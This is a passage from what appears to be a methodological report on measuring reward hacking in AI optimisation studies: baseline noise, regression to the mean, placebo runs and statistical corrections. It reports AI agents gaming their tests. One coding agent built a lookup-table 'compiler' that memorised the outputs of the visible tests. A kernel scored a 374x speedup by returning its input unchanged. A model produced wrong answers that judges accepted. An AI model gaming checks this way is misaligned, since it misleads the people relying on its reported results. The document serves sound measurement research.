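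Language-model judges' scores are noisy because they depend on the choice of prompts and because a judge may give a different rating when asked again. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation from the choice of prompts at 0.09 points on WildBench, with 988 prompts, and 0.54 on AlpacaEval 2, with 805. Their estimates leave out the variation between repeated ratings because they use the published ratings as they are, and Hu and Tang's tasks avoid it by using fixed scoring rules. If this variation differs from candidate to candidate, it makes the winner's curse worse. It doesn't include a judge's consistent preference for certain phrases, which affects every rating in the same way.

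## Setting the baseline against which a gain is counted

Luck in the baseline's score affects every run that a study compares with it, not just one run as luck in a candidate's score does, so adding more candidate runs doesn't average it away.

### Errors in a shared baseline

Written out, the noise in a gain has two parts:

measured gain = true gain + candidate's error − baseline's error

A baseline that scores too low therefore raises every gain.

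Suppose a study times the original program once and compares that reading with timings of many rewrites that are no faster or slower. If the original's reading is one standard deviation too slow, 84% of the rewrites show a speedup, compared with 16% if it is one standard deviation too fast. This share depends only on where the original's reading ranks among all such readings, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Its average of 50% is a poor guide to the result of a study with one task and one baseline timing.

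Averaging several independent baseline timings helps, as this table shows for normally distributed errors.

| Baseline timings | Share of unchanged programs with a speedup (95% range) | Error in one run's gain, in standard deviations of a single timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 16% to 84% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 27% to 73% | 1.05 |
| 30 | 36% to 64% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 42% to 58% | 1.00 |

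Timing the baseline more than about four times does little to improve the measured gain of a single run. A rate over many runs needs far more timings, because an error in the baseline shifts the gains of all the runs together. The problem is worst when a study has few tasks and many runs per task, because the errors partly cancel across many tasks with separate baselines. Thirty timings taken within a minute on a busy machine may all be slow for the same reason, so they reduce the error much less than thirty independent timings would.

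### Tasks that the baseline failed

Researchers often build a test set from tasks that the current system gets wrong, because those leave room for improvement. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The researchers let it try each task once and keep the 50 or so that it fails. They then run the same agent on those tasks again, and it solves about 25. The pass rate has risen from 0% to about 50%, although the agent has not changed. On the discarded tasks, the pass rate would have fallen from 100% to about 50%.

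The effect on a hacking metric depends on where the hidden baseline comes from. Suppose the visible and hidden tests always agree about whether a program works. If the study takes both baseline scores from the failed attempt, both pass rates rise from 0% to 50%, and the false gain looks genuine. If it takes the hidden baseline from another attempt, half of the kept tasks already pass the hidden tests at baseline. The hidden pass rate stays at 50%, so the study finds a 50-point hacking gap without any hacking. An outcome label applied to each task counts about half of the visible gains as hacks.

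Requiring several failed attempts helps only if the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has a 50% pass probability, those that fail four times in a row still pass half the time on the fifth attempt. If the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks that fail once pass 33% of the time on the next attempt. This falls to 17% after four failures and 8% after ten.

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, explain that regression to the mean grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when a study follows up only people selected for their baseline value. In their example, someone whose HDL cholesterol averages 50 mg/dl happens to measure 30. The next reading will probably be closer to 50, and a doctor who prescribed a drug between the two readings might credit it for the rise.

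Tasks selected because their baseline scores fall below a cutoff will, on average, score higher on retesting even with no real change. If scores are normally distributed, the earlier formula for the average bias among runs above a threshold also gives the size of this rise, using the reliability and standard deviation of the baseline scores. With a reliability of 0.5, a standard deviation of 10 points and a cutoff 10 points below average, the selected tasks rise by an average of 7.6 points. If the researchers average four baseline measurements before selecting, the rise is 2.8 points.

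Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, reports a clear case. Schröder trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short programs print. The exam consisted of 889 programs that the original model had missed in all four attempts, though it got 12 of them right under the settings used later. After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right. Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without selecting for the model's failures. On this exam, the first round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, well within the uncertainty. (Two further rounds did help, raising it to 13.8% and then 16.7%.)

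On the new exam, the first round lowered accuracy by 37 points on the programs the original model got right and raised it by 4 points on those it missed. Because the original model missed 92% of the programs, the two changes almost cancelled out.

Rerunning the baseline would not have revealed this, because the original model got the same programs right each time under fixed settings. But retraining changes which programs a model gets right, even when it doesn't make the model better overall. Two versions that Schröder trained on the same data with different random seeds also disagreed, with only the first right on 87 programs and only the second right on 57. In such cases, a study needs new tasks as well as a second baseline run.

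Many benchmarks select questions that models get wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models could answer, but models still scored above zero on the finished benchmark. GPT-4o, for example, scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

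*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a looser filter. It kept an easy question if any model on a panel failed it at least once in four tries. With five models, a question that each model answers correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing this filter. The top five models tested later score 96% to 98%. The paper uses the benchmark to measure consistency. Its results table omits the panel models, so the table can't show how much of those scores reflects progress since the panel.

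Regression to the mean doesn't explain every such pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of models item by item. Items with low accuracy in the old version mostly improved, and items with high accuracy mostly got worse. Regression to the mean predicts this, and items near 0% or 100% have little room to become more extreme. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics and law, and more items reliably improved than chance would produce.

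### One baseline score for two tests

A hacking metric based on gains needs a baseline for both the proxy score and the true objective. If both use the same scale, such as accuracy on visible and hidden questions, a study can compare a candidate's two scores with a single baseline score. Any error in that baseline then affects both gains.

Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 55% in its only evaluation. A new prompt that is no better scores 60% on both the visible and the hidden questions. Against the 55% baseline, it gains 5 points on each, so the hidden questions seem to confirm the false gain. If the original prompt had scored 60% in a separate evaluation on the hidden questions, the hidden gain would be zero, and the new prompt would count as a hack under an outcome label.

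This error, like other shared errors, can also conceal an exploit. If the new prompt uses a trick that raises only its visible score, to 65%, its hidden score still appears to rise by 5 points.

The next table shows what happens to unchanged runs when the proxy baseline is one standard deviation too low. The two tests are equally noisy, and the candidates' errors are independent.

| Baseline for the true objective | Runs with a gain on both tests | Runs with only a proxy gain (labelled as hacks) |
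| --- | --- | --- |
| The same reading, one standard deviation too low | 71% | 13% |
| A separate, accurate reading | 42% | 42% |
| A separate reading, one standard deviation too high | 13% | 71% |

Each test needs its own baseline when the tests measure different things, like the isolated speed and training throughput that Zhao and colleagues compared in their kernel study, or when one set of questions is easier than the other. In *TAME* (2026), a study of loops that revise prompts, the starting prompt scored 0.41 on the validation items and 0.39 on the test items. Comparing the final prompt's two scores directly would count this 2-point difference as an exaggerated gain. Measuring each gain from the starting prompt's score on the same set removes the difference. The loops still overstated their gains by 5 to 7 points with 10 validation items per category, but by only about 1 point with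 40.

### A baseline that won an earlier selection

Often the baseline is itself the best-scoring of several candidates from an earlier round, so its score is inflated and later gains look too small, as in the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. If the baseline is overrated by 2 points, an exploit worth 1 point will usually show no gain and go uncounted, as will a genuine improvement of the same size.

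*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this bias as a safeguard. In its setting, a team scores several models once on a set of items, keeps the best as the "parent", and trains it further to produce a "child". The team then wants to know whether the child is better than the parent. The usual advice is to discard the parent's old scores and test both models on new items. Reusing the old scores takes one new evaluation per item instead of two, so 256 evaluations give 256 comparisons rather than 128.

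The audit looks only at items where parent and child disagree. A repair is an item that the child gets right and the parent got wrong, and a regression is the reverse. If the child is no better, repairs should make up at most half of the disagreements on average. The audit accepts the child if flipping a fair coin once per disagreement would have at most a 5% chance of giving at least as many heads as there were repairs. With eight disagreements, for example, it requires at least seven repairs.

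Chen and Li prove that whichever parent wins the selection, the audit accepts a child that is no better at most 5% of the time. A parent is more likely to win if it got an item right, so selection favours regressions over repairs and makes acceptance harder. The proof allows the candidates to succeed and fail on the same items, as related models often do. It requires the following conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one distribution, including any new items that the team adds to the audit.
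- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the scoring is the same in the selection and the audit.
- The team keeps the highest-scoring parent and breaks ties by a fixed rule.
- The team fixes the data, method and random seeds for training each possible child before seeing the selection scores.
- The team decides the number of comparisons before evaluating the child.

The last two conditions rule out trying versions until one looks good. Chen and Li construct a case with 19 items and two children, neither better than the parent. Keeping whichever child scores higher on the reused items raises the false acceptance rate to 5.3%. The guarantee also covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over a series of updates.

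In experiments with two language models on word inflection and bank customers' messages, reusing scores understated the child's gain by an average of 1.07 to 1.75 points. This bias can reverse if the child benefits more from the choice of items than its parent did, but the 5% limit still holds. Of 112 earlier updates that had all helped, the audit with reused scores accepted 99, and an audit on new items with the same budget accepted 86. In two later experiments planned in advance, neither audit led to clearly better accuracy.

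The guarantee concerns gains on the audited score, so a child that has learned to exploit that score can make a real gain on it and pass the audit. This would be useful in a hacking study because the audit would keep most lucky measurements out of the pool of gains without excluding exploits that work. But the guarantee doesn't apply to kernel speedups, which aren't right-or-wrong scores, or to agents that see the proxy score and keep revising.

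### Which comparison to use

Outside such audits, a study should usually score the baseline and the candidate on the same items, so that differences in item difficulty cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at an accuracy of about 50%. Two models tested on separate problems must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance. Using the same problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that when models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so repetition is often worth the extra computation.

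If the baseline run helped choose the tasks, Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends a duplicate baseline, which means measuring the same tasks again for the analysis, preferably on a different occasion. In the example with a 50% pass probability, the second baseline run also passes half of the selected tasks, and the false gain disappears.

A measured gain, which statisticians call a change score, is the final score minus the whole baseline score. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) instead fits a line that predicts final scores from baseline scores and subtracts only the predicted part. Let *r* be the correlation between baseline and final scores, and suppose both have the same spread. Relative to comparing final scores alone, the variance is 2(1 − *r*) with change scores and 1 − *r*² with ANCOVA. At a correlation of 0.5, change scores give the same variance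 as ignoring the baseline, while ANCOVA lowers it by a quarter. At 0.9, the two methods give almost the same variance.

Adjusting for the baseline score works well when researchers randomly assign runs to two conditions, for example with and without a warning against cheating, because any baseline difference between the groups is then due to chance. It can mislead when two models really start at different levels. Suppose one model starts at 60% and another at 40%, and neither improves. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.5, the predicted final difference is 10 points. The actual difference is still 20, so the first model appears to have a 10-point advantage. Change scores correctly show no gain for either model, provided the researchers didn't select tasks because the models failed them at baseline.

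Many optimisation studies start every run from the same program. The runs' baseline timings then differ only by noise, so subtracting a pooled baseline is usually better than subtracting each run's own. This may not hold when the machine or the time of day slows both the baseline and final timings of a run. If those two timings have a correlation above 0.5, subtracting the run's own baseline leaves less noise than subtracting even a perfectly measured pooled one.

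## Measuring again to separate luck from hacking

Even with a perfect baseline, the candidate's own score is too high on average, because the search picked it for a high reading. Measuring the candidate again with readings that weren't used to select it corrects this. A better test of the true objective can't replace this step, because a lucky gain and an exploit both fail that test.

### Three measurements of one gain

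Suppose a search picks a program that scores 12 points above the baseline on the proxy. The researchers score both again and find a gain of 7. The gain on the test of the true objective is 3.

| Measurement | Gain | Drop from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy score used to pick the program | 12 | |
| Proxy score measured afresh | 7 | 5 (luck) |
| True objective | 3 | 4 (possibly hacking) |

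Without the fresh proxy score, the study would report a hacking gap of 9 points, and more than half of it would be luck.

The baseline needs a fresh measurement too, because reusing an unluckily low reading would inflate both the 12 and the 7.

The split into 5 and 4 is correct only on average. In a single run, the 5 points could be 2 points of good luck in the original reading and 3 points of bad luck in the fresh one. Over many runs the fresh errors cancel, as long as nobody uses the fresh scores to pick runs again. If a study reports only the runs with the best fresh gains, that is a new selection, and another measurement is needed to estimate those gains.

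All three gains must also be on the same scale. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a survey of how researchers evaluate self-improving AI systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out that the gap between two gains can't be determined from the data without a common scale. For example, subtracting a 4-point rise in accuracy from a 1.3× speedup gives a meaningless number.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, comes close to this design. Its researchers recompute each run's score on the public test items and on held-out ones. They give language-model judges both scores, the code, and a record of what the agent read and wrote. But the public items are the same as before, so recomputing the score doesn't remove any luck in which items the public set contains.

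### Which errors disappear

Some noise comes from repeating a run, because timings vary and a language model may answer the same question differently. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully prevent this. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, asked an unchanged model the same 200 maths problems twice with sampling off. They found that 8.0% of the answers switched between right and wrong with 64 requests in progress at once, and 2.0% switched with one request at a time.

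Other noise comes from the choice of tests. A program may, by chance, score higher on the 50 visible tests than it would on another 50 of the same kind. Rerunning the same tests reproduces this luck exactly, so removing it requires new tests.

A proxy can make the same mistake every time it scores the same output. A judge may always reward certain phrases, or a speed test may never include the inputs that a kernel fails on.

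| Source of the gain | Same items again | New items of the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky timing or sampling | disappears | disappears |
| Lucky choice of items | returns | disappears |
| Memorised answers to the items | returns | disappears |
| A judge's fixed preference | returns | returns |

The simple three-way split misclassifies memorisation as luck when the fresh measurement uses new items, because an agent that memorised the old items loses its gain. It's therefore worth measuring the proxy again on both the same items and new ones. If the 12-point gain becomes 10 on the same items and 7 on new ones, 2 points were run-to-run luck, and 3 were either luck in the items or overfitting to them.

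Repeating a measurement with the same proxy can never expose the proxy's fixed mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. It compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the training record looks the same too, however long it gets. A monitor that uses only this record raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is hacking. Information about correctness has to come from another source, such as people who check a sample of the accepted answers.

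### When fixed errors win the selection

A fixed error can inflate the winner's score even if no system tries to exploit it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and describe it with a simple model:

proxy score = true value + normally distributed error

Selecting outputs for high proxy scores favors those with high true values and those with large upward errors, as in the winner's curse. Here, though, the error is tied to the output, so a judge that overrates an essay will also overrate it on a second scoring.

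The gains of 12, 7 and 3, including the 4 points that "may be hacking", could arise even if every candidate is an honest attempt. Suppose the measured gains average zero across all candidates, and true differences account for 25% of their variance, fixed errors for 33% and run-to-run noise for 42%. If all three are normal and independent, a candidate with a measured gain of 12 has an expected fresh gain of 12 × (0.25 + 0.33), or about 7, and an expected true gain of 12 × 0.25 = 3.

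Some researchers would call those 4 points hacking anyway. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. It measures hacking by the reward model's expected error on the chosen answer. If errors are normally distributed, this expected error keeps growing as the number of answers rises. The paper shows that adding random noise to the scores before choosing stops the growth, because the noise makes the largest fixed errors harder to find, though it also makes the best answers harder to find.

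Manheim and Garrabrant say that this divergence is unavoidable with any inexact proxy. How much it matters depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens to the expected true value when one keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error is light-tailed, so that extreme errors are very rare, and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and the true value has much lighter tails, the expected true value falls back to the average of all outputs.

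In this illustration, the true value and the light-tailed error each follow a standard normal distribution, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, light-tailed error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When scoring errors have heavy tails, an output that scores 20 is probably worse than one that scores 3. A score of 20 requires either an extraordinarily good output or a very large error, and the error is far more likely.

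El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They warn that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. Kernel benchmarks may be more prone to extreme errors than reward models. The kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a speedup of 374× is the sort of error expected in a heavy tail. Repeating the measurement would give the same speedup each time, so a study should have someone read the code of its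 highest-scoring runs whatever the new measurement shows.

The test of the true objective can make the same mistakes as the proxy. Chen and colleagues treat the case in which it shares a fraction λ of the proxy's fixed bias. The gain on the better test then overstates the real one by λ times the rise in that bias. Suppose two language-model judges supplied the 7 and the 3, and the better judge shares half of the proxy judge's bias. Then

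real gain + bias = 7

real gain + ½ × bias = 3

and the bias is 8 points and the real gain −1. The system got worse, although all three measurements showed an improvement. Using a judge from another model family doesn't guarantee a low λ. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judges from other families accepted them too. Estimating λ takes a reference without the bias, such as a program that checks the answer, a set of labelled examples or a panel of experts.

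### The lookup-table compiler

The lookup-table compiler in SpecBench is an example of a large fixed error. The coding agent ran the visible test programs through an ordinary C compiler and stored their outputs. Its own "compiler" computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's text, looks up the stored output and emits code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

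Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table instead because it scored 44 points higher on the visible tests, although it scored 43 points lower on the hidden ones.

Repeating the visible tests would not shrink that 97-point gap, because the table gives the same output every time. Luck in the choice of tests can't explain it either. If the task's 46 visible tests were independent, the pass rate would have a standard error of at most 7.4 points, and the best of 100 equally good programs would exceed its true rate by about 18 points on average.

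The table has no entries for new tests of individual features, so it would fail them. A study that remeasured only with such tests would therefore attribute nearly all of the 97 points to luck. Rerunning the old tests prevents this mistake, and so does reading the code.

### Does overfitting the public tests count as hacking?

Most overfitting is less blatant than a lookup table. A search may keep whichever heuristic does best on the public cases, and some of that heuristic's advantage will be specific to those cases. Researchers disagree about whether this is reward hacking.

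Zhao and colleagues counted it as hacking on the contest problems in their early study. The argument for this view is that the score overstates how well the program works, and the reason makes no difference to the user. Moya and colleagues define a hack just as broadly, as any wrong answer that the checker accepts.

Gabor and colleagues draw the line at hardcoding answers and tampering with tests. They write that a heuristic solution might be a desirable "best effort" when the agent can't solve the problem, though they still class it as misaligned. If a legitimate program passes the visible tests and misses an unusual case in the held-out ones, they count the alarm as a false positive. A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, makes a related objection to regressional Goodhart. Its author would rather keep Goodhart's name for things that go unexpectedly wrong, and regards the regressional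 kind as plain irreducible error. (The author concedes that people may underestimate how large that error is.)

The better definition depends on what the rate is for. It should count all overfitting if the reader is deciding how far to trust a public score, but not if the reader is comparing how readily two models cheat, because a benchmark can raise every model's "hacking" rate simply by having fewer public cases. Hu and Tang found large gaps even when the model that wrote the instructions never saw the selection items.

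A control run can separate luck from hacking. The same agent searches with the same number of public cases, but it sees only the total score and not the cases' contents. Picking the best of many attempts still favors those that got lucky on these cases, so any extra gap between public and held-out scores in the ordinary runs comes from the agent being able to read the cases.

### Honest gains that don't carry over

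The remaining 4 points in the example can also come from an honest improvement to something that hardly affects the true objective. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times faster, then

training speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If a kernel takes 2% of training time, making it 1.3× faster speeds up training by only 0.46%, less than a sixtieth of the kernel's own speedup.

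A study can get around this by comparing the measured training speedup with the one the formula predicts, or by timing the kernel itself inside the training loop. Timing the kernel is usually much easier, because a 30% kernel speedup is easier to detect than a 0.46% training speedup.

For tests without such a formula, researchers can calibrate with solutions they know to be honest. They run real improvements by trusted programmers through the same two tests, and the share labeled "hack" is the false-alarm rate for honest progress.

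SpecBench's reference programs show that a gap of zero is possible, but Zhao and colleagues built them to pass both sets of tests, so their gaps don't show what to expect from ordinary honest work. The C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision is more useful. Its developers never optimised it on SpecBench, so it can't have overfitted the visible tests, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. The 46 visible tests check only ordinary language features, while 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler's gap suggests that about 15 points of an agent's gap on that task (the median was 55) could come from the difference between the two sets of tests. One compiler is weak evidence for a correction, and a dozen independently written ones would be much better.

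Gabor and colleagues' results allow a similar check. Their three coding agents submitted about 262 legitimate programs that passed the visible tests on the problems with sound tests. Four of these failed a held-out test, and each failed only one. The outcome label therefore falsely flags about 1.5% of these programs. That rate is much lower than for kernels, probably because the held-out cases come from the same collection as the visible ones.

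### Placebo runs

A placebo run sends the unchanged baseline through the whole pipeline as if it were a new candidate. The resulting hacking rate is the noise floor, measured without assuming normal distributions or independent errors.

Xu and colleagues used repeat measurement to check a statistic from research on self-training. A problem counts as newly reachable if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. They ran the original model, Qwen3-8B, twice on 60 competition problems, with no training between runs. In the first run, it failed all 128 attempts on 25 problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, or 28%, because of regression to the mean. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts and a 72% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128.

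All seven problems had exactly one success, so the obvious fix was to require two, which gave a floor of zero. But every training experiment in the study had begun by evaluating the untrained model, so the researchers had 11 such evaluations and could compare them in 110 ordered pairs. Across all pairs, the floor with two successes was 5.8%, and in the worst pair it was 13.6%. One of their self-training methods had scored 4.8%, which looks like a small effect against a floor of zero but no effect against 5.8%.

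They also checked how many evaluations it takes to estimate the floor reliably. With four, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. With nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the value from all eleven.

The researchers finally succeeded by pooling the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. They then tested each problem's later success rate against this baseline, with a correction for testing many problems. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from the trained model, they found no improvement in any case.

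A placebo for a hacking rate has to copy the search as well as the final test. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that beats the current best score. If the errors are independent, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the average reported gain is 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, while the expected gain on a separate test is zero.

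For a kernel study, this means replacing every working kernel the agent wrote with the original, timing it the way the agent did, choosing the best reading by the same rule, and passing that reading on to the training test. Timing the original only once per run would make the floor look too low. In the earlier example with 20 steps and 1% timing noise, the 1.02× rule labelled 32% of unchanged kernels as hacks. That example averages the speedup over three runs. If each run timed the original only once, the average would have noise of about 0.6%, and the placebo would put the floor below 0.1%. The 32 unmodified programs that Liu and colleagues scored are a placebo of this simpler kind, so they show how noisy the timings are but not how much a search would inflate the scores by selecting the best ones.

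Placebo runs are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that 17 reported a similar control, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance of changes.

If none of 11 independent placebo runs produces a false hack, the floor could still be as high as 24% (the 95% upper confidence bound). It takes about 60 runs without a false hack to lower that bound to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%. Placebo runs also don't replace calibration on honest improvements, because an unchanged program has no gain that could fail to carry over.

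### How many measurements are enough

For tests made of separate items, the required number depends on how much the difference between candidate and baseline varies from item to item. Let *v* be the variance of that difference. When each item is either right or wrong, *v* is the share of items on which the two programs disagree, minus the square of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

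number of items = 7.85 × *v* / gain²

In Hu and Tang's experiments, *v* was between about 0.03 and 0.2.

| Gain to detect | Items needed, *v* = 0.1 | Items needed, *v* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Hu and Tang's 64-item check removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still very uncertain because the standard error on 64 items is 5.6 points when *v* is 0.2.

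If answers vary from run to run, part of *v* comes from that variation and part from real differences between items. Repeating the same items reduces only the first part. Suppose the parts are 0.10 and 0.05, respectively, and a study uses 200 items. The standard error is 2.7 points with one answer per item and 1.9 with four. Using 800 items with one answer each, which takes the same number of answers as the four repeats, lowers it to 1.4. New items therefore reduce the error more than repeats do, but repeats are useful when the benchmark has no more items.

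For timings, the formula is

timings of each version = 15.7 × (noise / speedup)²

With 1% noise, a 2% speedup takes four independent timings of each version, and the 0.46% speedup in training takes about 73.

These numbers are for measuring a single gain. Estimating a hacking rate also requires enough runs. With 100 runs in the pool of gains, a rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if every label is correct.

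### The three groups, measured four times

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 100 hack, 200 improve honestly and 700 change nothing, so the correct hacking rate among gains is 33%. Suppose the researchers average four fresh measurements of each gain on both tests, which reduces the standard deviation of the error from 5 points to 2.5. They also count a gain on either test only if it exceeds 5 points.

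| Group | Runs with a proxy gain | Of these, no gain on the true objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hack | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| Improve honestly | 195.5 | 4.4 |
| Change nothing | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| All | 309.1 | 115.5 |

The behaviour label gives 97.7/309.1, or 32%, and the outcome label gives 115.5/309.1, or 37%. Neither the repetition nor the threshold would have achieved this alone:

| Measurements | Threshold | Behaviour label | Outcome label |
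| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 0 | 15% | 35% |
| 1 | 5 | 23% | 53% |
| 4 | 5 | 32% | 37% |
| Exact | 0 or 5 | 33% | 33% |

With a threshold of zero, repeating the measurement doesn't help, because half of the unchanged runs still count as gains. Raising the threshold without repeating the measurement makes the outcome label worse, because more of the honest improvements fall short on the true objective and fewer hacks rise above zero by luck.

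The outcome label's 35% in the top row is closer to the true value than the 37% further down, but this is a coincidence, because only 21% of the labelled runs were hacks with one measurement and no threshold. That share rises to 83% with four measurements and a threshold of 5.

*TAME* found a similar benefit from a threshold in real loops that revise prompts. When the loops accepted any edit that scored higher on the selection items, 54 of 120 accepted edits (45%) brought no gain on a large test set, so labeling by outcome would have counted them as hacks. Accuracy on the test set fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of those 10 loops, but in none of the 10 when edits had to improve the score by a required margin.

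A threshold of 5 suits the example because every real gain is worth 10. An exploit worth 6 points would pass it only 66% of the time with four measurements and 79% with sixteen. It's best to set the threshold below the smallest gain that matters, and then repeat the measurements until the noise is much smaller than the difference between that gain and the threshold.

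## Correcting the numbers when nothing can be measured again

Sometimes a fresh measurement is impossible because the company has withdrawn the model, nobody kept the programs, or the reader has only a published table. Geneticists face a similar selection bias. They test genetic variants, often around a million or more, for links with a disease or trait and report the strongest links, which tend to be weaker when they repeat the study. Geneticists and statisticians have developed corrections that use only the original data, but each correction relies on an assumption in place of the missing measurement.

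A correction that uses no new data can reduce the bias but isn't guaranteed to remove it. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, point out that when a study reports only top-ranked effects that also passed a significance threshold, no unbiased estimate of those effects exists. Their own estimator is unbiased only because it adds data from a second study. A correction without new data also needs an estimate of the noise, which has to come from repeated timings or from the results on individual test items.

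### Shrinking gains towards the average

The simplest correction is the earlier formula for the expected true gain. It moves each measured gain towards the average gain of all runs, keeping a share of its distance from that average equal to the reliability. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It is an *empirical Bayes* method because it uses the data to estimate the prior, which is the spread of true gains assumed before looking at a particular run. If the measured gains have a variance of 50 and the noise has a variance of 25, the true gains have a variance of about 25, so the reliability is one half.

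Hu and Tang tried this on one of their loops of self-written instructions, estimating the reliability from the loop's own records without using held-out items. With 16 selection items, the winners' average lead over the other candidates was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out value afterward. Individual runs varied a lot around this average, because the reliability estimated from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

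The formula assumes that true gains follow a normal distribution, but hacking data break this assumption among the largest gains. Most rewrites change the score little, while a working exploit can raise it far more than anything else in the dataset. Suppose the average gain is zero, the reliability is one half, the noise is 5 points, and an exploit really does raise the proxy score by 40 points. If the measured gain is also 40, the formula cuts it to 20, as if the exploit were an ordinary run that got very lucky. With only 5 points of noise, an ordinary run would almost never gain 40.

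A mixture prior avoids this by allowing for two kinds of run. In the next table, 95% of the true gains come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other 5% come from one with a standard deviation of 30. Both distributions have a mean of zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Measured gain | Estimate with a normal prior, reliability 0.5 | Estimate with the mixture prior |
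| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 20 | 39 |

Fitting one normal distribution to all of these runs, exploits included, doesn't solve the problem. The exploits raise the reliability to 0.73, so the formula still cuts a measured gain of 40 to 29, and it now cuts a gain of 5 only to 3.7, which is too high for ordinary runs.

Hu and Tang's data had outliers at the other end because a few rewrites were catastrophic, so the normal model overstated the reliability. Using the actual distribution of held-out effects instead reduced the average error in the predicted share of real gain from 0.064 to 0.034. Hayashi (2025) also reports that the choice of prior significantly affects the results of such models.

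In a study with 38 results, the wide part of the mixture prior might be estimated from only two or three runs, which would make it unreliable. The mixture also can't distinguish an exploit from a breakthrough, since both are large gains that are probably not luck, so someone still has to check the code or the true objective.

### Tweedie's formula

Another version of empirical Bayes needs no explicit prior. The statistician Bradley Efron examined it in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which traces the formula to a 1956 paper. It assumes normal noise with a known standard deviation σ:

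expected true gain = measured gain + σ² × (slope of ln *f* at the measured gain)

where *f* is the density of measured gains, that is, how many runs fall around each reading. If runs become rarer as readings get higher, the slope is negative and the correction is downward. The reason is that many more runs have slightly lower true gains than slightly higher ones, so more runs arrive at a given reading by good luck than by bad luck.

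In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 100 runs hack, 200 improve honestly and 700 change nothing. Real gains are worth 10 points and the noise is 5. There are about 28.4 runs per point around a reading of 11 and 21.9 around a reading of 13, so the slope of the logarithm is ln(21.9/28.4)/2 = −0.13. Multiplying this by 25, the square of the noise, gives a correction of about −3.2, which reduces a measured gain of 12 to 8.8. This is right because 88% of the runs that measure 12 have a true gain of 10 and the rest have a true gain of zero, for an average of 8.8.

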